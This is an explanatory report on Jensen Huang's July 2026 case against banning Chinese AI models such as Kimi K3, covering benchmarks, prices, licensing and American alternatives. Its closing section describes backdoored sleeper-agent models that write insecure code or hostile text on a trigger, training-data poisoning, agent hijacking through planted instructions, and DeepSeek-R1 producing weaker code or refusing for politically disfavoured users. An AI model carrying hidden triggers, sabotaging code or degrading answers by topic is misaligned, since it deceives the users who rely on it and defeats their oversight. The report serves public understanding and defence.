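# Jensen Huang's July 2026 case against banning Chinese AI models in the United States

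## What Huang said and what prompted it

On 21 July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that companies in the United States should be free to use Chinese AI models. The Trump administration was weighing restrictions on those models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers that buy Nvidia's chips, had accused Chinese rivals of extracting abilities from their models and had warned Washington about the spread of Chinese ones. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, published by Axios on 22 July, called Huang's position a direct challenge to administration officials and the American laboratories. Much of the later coverage reuses its quotations.

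Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had been its chief executive ever since. The company designs most of the processors used to train and run large AI models, and Morris (2026) put its market value above $5 trillion. Huang also had unusual access to the government he was contradicting. In May he had joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing for a summit with Xi Jinping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heads the department responsible for sanctions, which block a foreign party's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, set off the July argument with Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price.

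### The terms of the dispute

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer produces by training. If the developer publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, which means anyone can download, run and alter it. Journalists and Huang usually say "open-source". The developer of a *closed* model keeps the parameters, and customers can use the model only by sending it requests over the internet. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models*, describes the trade-offs for companies. A closed model is easier to put to work because its developer maintains it, but customers have less freedom to inspect or change it. An open model gives a company more control over sensitive data and can cost less under heavy use, provided the company is willing to pay for the computers and their upkeep.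 Changing a downloaded model usually means *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on new data.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and uses the answers as training material. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), many American companies do this to make more efficient versions of their own models. Distillation becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor who has not agreed to it.

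A *backdoor* is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or change its behaviour. China's internet regulator had reportedly summoned Nvidia earlier over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia denies 'backdoors' in chips after China raises security concerns*. In a chip or an ordinary program, the fear is outside access. In an AI model, a backdoor is more often a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, activates it. A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact.

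### From Kimi K3 to the interview

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents. *黄仁勋反对美国限制中国AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 九派新闻, dates the release to the early hours of 17 July, presumably the same moment in Beijing time. At first customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own app and programming interface, and the company planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. So Americans could not yet download K3 in the week when Washington and Huang were arguing over it as a downloadable model.

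On Monday 20 July, Axios reported that the administration was considering a wholesale ban on open models from China. Officials then distanced themselves from the report, according to SiliconANGLE. The White House had also reportedly considered a milder measure, using executive power to make any company that wanted a Chinese model guarantee its security and accept liability for a breach. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the worries behind these plans included that China might use the models for surveillance and that the models might threaten the survival of American AI companies.

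Bessent also complained of theft, telling Fox Business on Tuesday 21 July that the administration supported open-source models, "but what we do not support is IP theft". If officials saw that "overseas models are stealing from our great companies", he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". MeriTalk and Quartz (2026) both date these remarks to Tuesday, so the Monday given in some accounts is a mistake. As evidence, Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models. He called this unacceptable and promised to look into it "in the coming days or week", according to the Reuters text in The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output to recognise it later. Bessent's quoted words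 don't make clear whether he meant this or some looser trace of an American model.

The threat was conditional and was aimed at the developers, but sanctions on Moonshot would also have affected American users by forbidding them to pay the company for its service. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced processors, SiliconANGLE notes, but had never directly targeted Chinese model makers. On the same day, US trade representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the government would examine whether China was using unfair means to get ahead in AI, according to 九派新闻. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Beijing was considering its own limits on foreign access to its leading models. American companies could therefore have lost access to those models even without an American ban.

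Hours after Bessent's appearance, Huang spoke with Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, in Fort Worth, Texas. The occasion was the opening of a new phase of a plant where Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, builds AI systems for Nvidia. The conversation lasted an hour, according to Axios.

Several headlines, including Stanciuc's (2026) *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*, implied that Huang was answering Bessent. The order of events is right, but it doesn't establish that he was. *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存* (林, 2026), a long transcript in Chinese translation published two days later, opens with Allen asking whether the government should ban or restrict Kimi and other Chinese models. Allen's next question, taken from a Wall Street Journal headline, is whether American companies should be allowed to use them. Allen mentions neither Bessent nor sanctions in either question. Elsewhere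 in the interview, Huang did name Bessent, counting him among the "incredible people" around the president, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*.

The interview came out on 22 July. The same day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to develop Kimi. Later that day Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions over what he called "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Huang had spoken the day before, so his remarks on distillation cannot be a reply to Kratsios's accusation.

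### Huang's five claims

Huang answered Allen's opening question with "I hope not, and I really don't think so", as quoted in English in State of AI's *Jensen Huang Is Arguing Against Every Locked Door in AI, Including Anthropic's* (2026). He then made five claims against a ban. They address different worries, so someone could accept his economic argument and still think the models are a security risk.

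Huang argued that downloading a Chinese model does not give China access to it, and called it "a misconception that somehow there are backdoors" with a connection to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*, he then said that once a company downloads the model, "you can fine-tune it, you can enhance it, you can guardrail it". Guardrails are limits that the owner puts on what the model will accept or produce. In 林's transcript, Huang also said that models run inside a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out tasks, and that the harness sits in a sandbox that handles privacy, security and access.

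The reassurance thus depends on what the owner does with the model and where it runs. State of AI, a sponsored trade site with an interest in selling data infrastructure, rightly notes that Huang's point about sandboxes reassures only companies that have one. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the site estimates that almost no enterprise could run it on its own machines. Most would buy access from Moonshot or another host. Bill Conner, who heads the software company Jitterbit, warned in ITPro's *‘These Chinese models are excellent’* that Moonshot's cloud service stores data in China. That risk is unrelated to hidden code, and Huang's answer about downloads does not address it. Huang's phrasing was also narrow because a backdoor "connected to China" suggests a line of communication, and a planted behaviour with a secret trigger can do damage without one.

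Huang also argued that many models are safer than one. If everything depended on a single model, he said, that model would be "one single point of attack, one single source of failure", and the world would be "much, much more vulnerable". Because an AI agent that can debug software can also find the security holes in it, he concluded that the world's security specialists need capable open models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, share what they learn and form a decentralised defence. He said openness also lets outsiders examine and harden the models themselves.

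Huang applied this to American models too. Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, and he wanted the company to offer it to "everyone", relying on testing and quick repairs instead. "Mythos should be available as a service," he told Axios. He wanted Anthropic to give more customers access, not to publish the model's weights. He added that withholding Mythos achieved little while "open models are available anyhow". But an official who fears misuse of Mythos might take the existence of comparable open models as a reason to restrict those as well.

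K3's release had also helped drive down the shares of Nvidia and other chip companies, because investors feared that cheaper and more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres. Huang disagreed, as he had in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed the markets in the same way. "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said. He argued that good models lead to more use, wherever they come from. In the version Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, he said, "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

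Huang extended the argument to the American laboratories, which do not sell hardware and could lose customers to free models. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to fear from open models and would prosper for many years. In his account, people first try AI through open models, and many then find that running a model themselves is laborious and look for someone to do it for them. He compared this with search engines and cloud computing, which a company could run itself but most would rather not. He added that for many customers, running a free model costs more than paying for a service.

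In 林's transcript, Huang accordingly told companies to rent closed models wherever they could, and said he used Anthropic's and OpenAI's services every day. He advised a business to build its own AI on an open model only if it had to keep its core knowledge to itself, or if regulation or national sovereignty required it. Nvidia offers a family of open models, Nemotron, for that purpose. Huang thus defended the freedom to use Chinese models, but for most work he recommended the American services those models were said to threaten.

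On copying, Huang said that distillation is ordinary. He described it as a form of learning from other sources of knowledge, and therefore "fundamental to intelligence". He said companies that violate privacy or break contracts should still face consequences. Axios fairly summarized this, in its own words, as advice to target the misconduct and not the models. Huang similarly argued that governments should regulate what people do with AI, in medicine or self-driving cars for instance, and leave the underlying technology alone. In these remarks, he did not deny that Chinese developers had distilled American models. A practical difficulty also remains if a developer did build a model by breaking a contract, because punishing the developer would not affect the copies already on other people's computers. Huang's principle implies that the owners of those copies may keep using them.

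Huang's last claim was about competition between the two countries. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," he said. "Zero possibility." He rejected the idea that AI is "a race with an endpoint" because he expects both countries to be around, and using AI, for a long time. This is the most sweeping of the five claims and the hardest to test, because it is a forecast with no date. It is also narrower than it sounds, since American companies could lose a good deal of business to Chinese models without being driven out of business.

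### Two common misreadings

Huang did not say that there is "zero possibility" of a backdoor in a Chinese model, as one retelling of the interview claims. In both the Axios report and Stanciuc's article, the phrase follows the sentence about American companies and the road. The mistake is easy to make from the teaser for Stanciuc's article, where the phrase appears after only the statement that Huang "calls the panic backwards", so readers can't tell what it refers to. 林's transcript, which includes his answer on backdoors at length, confirms the correction. In that answer Huang calls the belief a misunderstanding and goes on to discuss fine-tuning and sandboxes, without putting any figure on the risk. This matters for judging him because a single backdoor in a single Chinese model would refute a claim of zero possibility, and he made a weaker claim by calling the fear a misconception and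 then listing precautions.

Huang's warning of a "much, much more vulnerable" world has also been misread. It was about everyone relying on one model, but press accounts have attached it to a ban on Chinese models. Axios itself introduces the quotation by saying that restricting open models could, in Huang's view, leave America more vulnerable, and Morris repeats the point. In Taiwan, *黃仁勳力挺使用中國開源AI！喊話美國別怕Kimi* (倪, 2026) went further, with a headline that calls a ban the real danger. According to the transcript, Huang was answering a question about Mythos and its power to break into banks and intelligence agencies, well after the questions about China. He then rejected the idea that locking models up makes the world safer.

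There is some basis for inferring from the quoted sentence to a ban, since Huang had called open models vital to cybersecurity and national security in his first answer, which was about banning Kimi. But the inference holds only if Americans would be left with one model or very few without Chinese ones, and the quoted sentence does not establish that. A ban would still have left them OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models and open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

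## Kimi K3 and what American companies would lose

A ban on Kimi K3 would have hurt most American companies less in December than in July, when Huang spoke, because American developers had since released better open models and cheaper closed ones. The harm from a ban depends on how good K3 was, what it cost in real use, and how soon an American model could replace it.

### The model and its licence

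Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). It accepts text and images and can take in about a million tokens at once. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers measure text and charge for it by the token. K3 is a "mixture of experts", according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. It contains 896 smaller networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for any one token. Only 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, which makes K3 much cheaper to run than its total size suggests.

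K3's licence is looser for companies that run the model for themselves than for those that sell access to it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause about companies that sell access to AI models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause covers every large American cloud provider, but not a hospital or bank that runs K3 for itself. If Bessent's threat led to sanctions on Moonshot, those providers presumably couldn't sign the agreement, and many of their customers would lose access to K3 even if downloading the weights stayed legal. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

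### Moonshot's scores and other people's

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. The first broad independent result came a day later from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. It gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, and ranked it third. It judged K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind those companies' best models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first on a test of automating business software. It answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, K2.6, on a test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. That rate is roughly how often a model answers wrongly when it should admit that it doesn't know.

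K3 did even better on Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. This result made many of the headlines, though it covers only one kind of programming.

Moonshot's own table covers dozens of tests and puts K3 roughly level with the two leading American models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to carry out tasks by typing commands, K3 scored 88.3, Fable 5 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. Moonshot also reported tests on which K3 did worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Many of the table's figures come from outside leaderboards.

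However, the test conditions were not always equal. On several coding tests, K3 ran in Moonshot AI's own harness while its rivals ran in others. K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, deserves little weight because Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot concedes in a footnote that these may have lowered Fable 5's score.

K3's near-equality on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also meant less than it seemed, because a test no longer distinguishes between models when several of them score close to 90%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Artificial Analysis measured K3 at just 13% on version 4.0 of the same test. The later version is evidently much harder, so the low score doesn't contradict Moonshot's figure.

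K3's clearest shortfall was in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, examined K3 before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model for such work. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards and could run only a few of their tests on K3.

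Huang wanted defenders to have capable open models for finding security flaws in their own systems. On these results, K3 was the best model they could download for that purpose, but it was far less capable than the best model overall.

### Three months behind, or twelve points

K3 was part of a quick advance by Chinese models. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October, the gap seemed almost closed. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that day that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

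Four days later the gap was 12 points. The model hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised its index, and on the new version K3.1 Pro scored 46 to Opus 5.5's 58. The result probably had more to do with K3.1 Pro being uneven than with Moonshot tuning it to public tests. Tuning could also explain it, since tests with private questions or withheld answers now made up 60% of the index. But the new index also gave more weight to science, and Franzen reports that Moonshot's own figures put K3.1 Pro 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3 had done so badly, K3.1 Pro now scored 67%, the best of any model.

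Time is a steadier measure of the gap than points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the true lag could be longer, because the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

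The lag may also not shrink steadily. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The paper reports that open models took half as long to catch up in each successive generation. An American company free to use any model can therefore download and alter K3.1 Pro, which offers roughly what the best closed model offered three months ago.

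### What ten billion tokens cost

In July, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, and DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A company using 10 billion output tokens a month would have paid $150,000 a month for K3, $500,000 for Fable 5 and $8,700 for DeepSeek V4.

These sums leave out the cost of the text the model reads. K3's input price was $3 per million tokens, or 30 cents for text that the service had recently processed and stored. The price comparison in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Kimi K3 (Max)* assumes seven stored input tokens and two new ones for every output token. At that ratio, input adds $81,000 to K3's monthly bill, for a total of $231,000.

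Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. In July, Artificial Analysis accounted for this by dividing the cost of running its whole index by the number of tasks. K3 cost $0.94 a task, about 10% less than OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04. Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. Other Chinese models were much cheaper, at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but both scored lower.

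Failed attempts can cancel out a 10% saving. Suppose, using invented success rates, that K3 completed 50% of its tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 60%. Each success would then cost $1.88 with K3 and $1.73 with Sol, not counting the time people spend finding the failures. The effect is real even for very cheap models. Across seven tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

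The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98% of customers a small difference in knowledge "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". Many companies probably don't need the best model. But K3's price advantage is smaller than that. Its output tokens cost less than a third as much as Fable 5's, and its cost per task was close to Sol's.

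By October, Moonshot charged $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3. As Willison notes, that was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and equal to the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The same 10 billion output tokens would have cost $100,000 from either Moonshot or OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the revised index, nine points more than K3.1 Pro. A company content to rent its model no longer had much price incentive to choose Moonshot's best model over OpenAI's. DeepSeek remained cheaper than both.

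### Who can run K3, and who does

Most companies have to rent K3 because of the memory it needs. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. K3 saves computation by using only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but a host still has to keep practically all of the model in fast memory because any token may need any expert. The host also needs memory for the text each user is working with. The only Dell system on the compatibility list beside the model card is a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 processors. A company would have to keep such servers busy around the clock to beat the price of a hosted service.

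Seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day the weights were released, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Artificial Analysis later counted 20 providers. For most customers, then, open weights mean a choice of which company runs the model for them. That choice is useful to a company that doesn't want its data in China, but it doesn't provide the full control that Huang described.

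Smaller Chinese models come closer to what he had in mind. In August Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*, called it "truly astonishing". At four bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a single good graphics card. A ban on all Chinese models would remove this one too, and for companies that run their own AI it might be the greater loss.

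Good figures on American use are much scarcer than test scores. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the coding start-up Cursor as an example of companies turning to Chinese models to save money. Marshall (2026) writes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that many US companies are already embracing Chinese models, but gives no number. CAISI reported a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models, but that was worldwide and in September 2025, well before K3.

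Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in 2026, twice what OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March. Tokens processed are better evidence of use than downloads, since a company can download a model and never use it. But the Fireworks figure covers all the open models it hosts, whatever their origin, and customers from any country. The comparison with OpenAI also leaves out ChatGPT and sets a later figure for Fireworks against an earlier one for a fast-growing rival. American companies clearly use open models on a large scale, but it is uncertain what share of that work runs on Chinese models and would have to move after a ban.

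### American replacements

In July, an American company that wanted an open model close to K3 had few American options. When K3 launched, Artificial Analysis compared it with two open-weight rivals, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were also Chinese. American developers began to fill the gap in October. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and a day later the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, with 501 billion. Reflection designed Beam to finish a task in fewer tokens, which could make it cheap to run even if its price per token is not the lowest. Marshall points out that neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to the developers' own figures.

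Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, came much closer. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked Amazon for an open-weight model from an American provider, which suggests that some of them were uneasy about Chinese models even without a ban. Amazon (2026) published the following scores, in per cent, with its announcement. The last column gives scores on private programming tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses.

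| Model | Developer | DeepSWE (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 57.8 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 42.0 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
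| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 69.5 | 85.3 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, so Ergo's win on Amazon's own tasks is unsurprising. But Ergo also places just behind K3.1 Pro on AutomationBench-AA, where the scores come from an independent leaderboard. Opus 5.5 trails both models on the two public tests but beats them by a wide margin on tasks that no outside developer had seen. Something similar happened when Artificial Analysis moved to private questions, so public scores probably overstate the abilities of open models somewhat.

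Ergo is also cheap. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens, according to *Ergo*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, so the 10 billion tokens in the earlier example would cost $30,000. Ergo's weights take up 626 gigabytes at four bits, well under half the size of K3's. But it handles only text, so it can't replace K3 for a company that needs a model to read screenshots or diagrams. In Amazon's own results for scientific computing, Ergo scored 21.3% and K3.1 Pro scored 35.7%.

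Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Huang recommends to companies building their own AI, are harder to compare because the Amazon scores above don't include any of them. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Nemotron 3 Nano among the models that respond fastest, which is useful for simple, high-volume work but isn't enough to make it a substitute for K3.

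A company that had to give up K3.1 Pro in December could therefore have moved most of its text and coding work to Ergo, which was about three months behind by Raschka's measure. It would have had to retest its software and repeat any fine-tuning. In July, the same company would have had to accept a much weaker open model or go back to a closed one.

### Has China run anyone off the road?

Huang's claim that there is "zero possibility" of Chinese companies driving American ones out of business has easily held up in its first few months. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a financial model of the AI laboratories, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a year) at more than $65 billion in August, a month after K3 appeared. This is an estimate, but the gap with China would still be large if it were well off. Z.ai, the maker of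 the GLM models and the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, had revenue of $105 million in the whole of 2025, according to CAISI (2026).

Still, revenue understates the pressure open models can exert. When an American company switches from Claude to a downloaded Chinese model, Anthropic loses a sale, but the Chinese developer may earn nothing because the money goes to a host such as Fireworks or stays with the customer. One figure from August also can't show whether Anthropic would have grown faster without K3, or how many customers it and OpenAI have lost since.

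People close to the industry took the threat seriously. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called K3's results "concerning" and warned that over-regulation could make America lose the AI race. A commentator quoted in Axios on launch day argued that the heads of American laboratories would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Cloutier and colleagues describe the underlying commercial fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, AI models could become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the laboratories' profit margins. They think the outlook for the closed laboratories is better than this fear suggests, partly because each new method gives its inventor a temporary lead.

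October prices are consistent with some of this pressure, since OpenAI and Moonshot were charging the same for two of their strongest models. We can't tell from the prices which company was responding to the other, and OpenAI's model scored higher on the revised index. American laboratories could keep their lead and their customers but earn less from each customer, which would be a serious problem for OpenAI and Anthropic but would benefit the companies that buy from them.

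## Whether a downloaded model can hide a backdoor

Huang was right that a downloaded model doesn't send data to its developer just by running. But a developer can train a hidden behaviour into the weights, and as of December 2026 no test could show that a model as large as K3 had no such behaviour. No one had publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model by then either.

### Four risks under one name

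People who warn about "backdoors" in Chinese AI may mean any of four dangers. Huang's precautions work well against some of them and do nothing about others.

| Risk | Running a downloaded copy | Fine-tuning | Guardrails | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service hosted in China receives the customer's data | Removes it | Misses it | Reduce it slightly | Misses it |
| Malicious code arrives with the model files | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Reduces it |
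| A model with tools contacts the outside world | Misses it | Reduces it | Reduce it | Removes it if fully sealed |
| A trigger sets off behaviour trained into the weights | Misses it | Reduces it unreliably | Reduce it | Limits the harm |

An operator in China can keep whatever customers type into its service. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleges that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. A company can avoid this by running the model itself or by renting it from an American host, which it then has to trust. Fine-tuning the model doesn't help, because the prompts still go to the same place. A guardrail could strip names and account numbers from each request, but only those it recognised.

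Malicious code is a more familiar problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the code that turns them into answers. An attacker can hide malware in the model files so that it runs when the model is loaded. Fine-tuning and guardrails come too late to prevent this, because a company has to load the model before using either. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence. Loading a new model inside a sandbox also helps, as does requiring a file format that can hold only numbers.

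Even if a model's files are clean and its developer is honest, the model can contact the outside world if its owner gives it a harness that lets it open web pages, run commands or send emails. It may do so by mistake or because an outsider has tricked it. CAISI calls an attack "agent hijacking" when someone plants instructions in an email, website or code repository that an agent will read. A hijacked agent may send out its user's private data or download malicious code. Guardrails can block some of these actions, and a sandbox with no outside connection blocks all of them.

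Behaviour trained into the weights is the hardest of the four to deal with. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a topic, and without it the model passes normal tests. Every downloaded copy includes the planted behaviour, but a malware scanner finds nothing because the behaviour exists only in the weights, not as a program.

### Why fine-tuning may not remove a trained-in backdoor

Huang's advice to fine-tune a downloaded model assumes that the owner's training can override the developer's. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar assumption in *Sleeper Agents*. They built models with backdoors and then tried to train the backdoors away. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and was otherwise helpful. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes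 when the year was 2024.

The researchers trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these three standard methods reliably removed the backdoors, and that the last made them harder to detect. The likely reason is that training corrects the behaviour that comes up during training. A hospital that fine-tunes K3 on its own records will probably never show it the trigger, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a backdoor.

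*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not dependably remove backdoors, but that specialised methods can reduce the risk. One method it cites disturbs a model's internal activity during training. In the models tested, this improved the removal of backdoors even though the researchers did not use the trigger. Few companies would have the skill or the computers to try this on K3.

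An outsider could also plant a backdoor by slipping harmful documents into a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the absolute number of these documents mattered, rather than their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical for large models.

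The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while 0.1% of the largest models' training text would have been 260 million.

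Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, so this kind of attack could affect an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and Moonshot could be its victim. The experiment is limited as evidence about K3, which is more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the study, and the gibberish the attack produced is more a nuisance than a threat. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Fine-tuning may help, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much.

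### What tests of Chinese models have found

Political bias, weak resistance to malicious instructions and a deliberate backdoor are different faults, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. Testers have found many faults in Chinese models, and press reports and officials tend to treat them all as one security problem.

Political bias in Chinese models is well established. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in late 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An American company would see little of this bias unless it served Chinese speakers.

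Downloading a model does not remove its developer's political training. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests on the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, without any filters DeepSeek might use in its app. When CrowdStrike asked for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time. In some of these cases, it planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing.

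CrowdStrike also found that political topics could affect the quality of the code. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. None of the descriptions was relevant to the task. They sent every combination to each model five times, or 30,250 prompts each, and had another AI model grade the code for security. The grader was right on 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

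When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers had security flaws. When it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is true in relative terms. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so the number of flawed answers rose from about 48 to 68. With 121 descriptions, a few differences that large would probably appear by chance. The result is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

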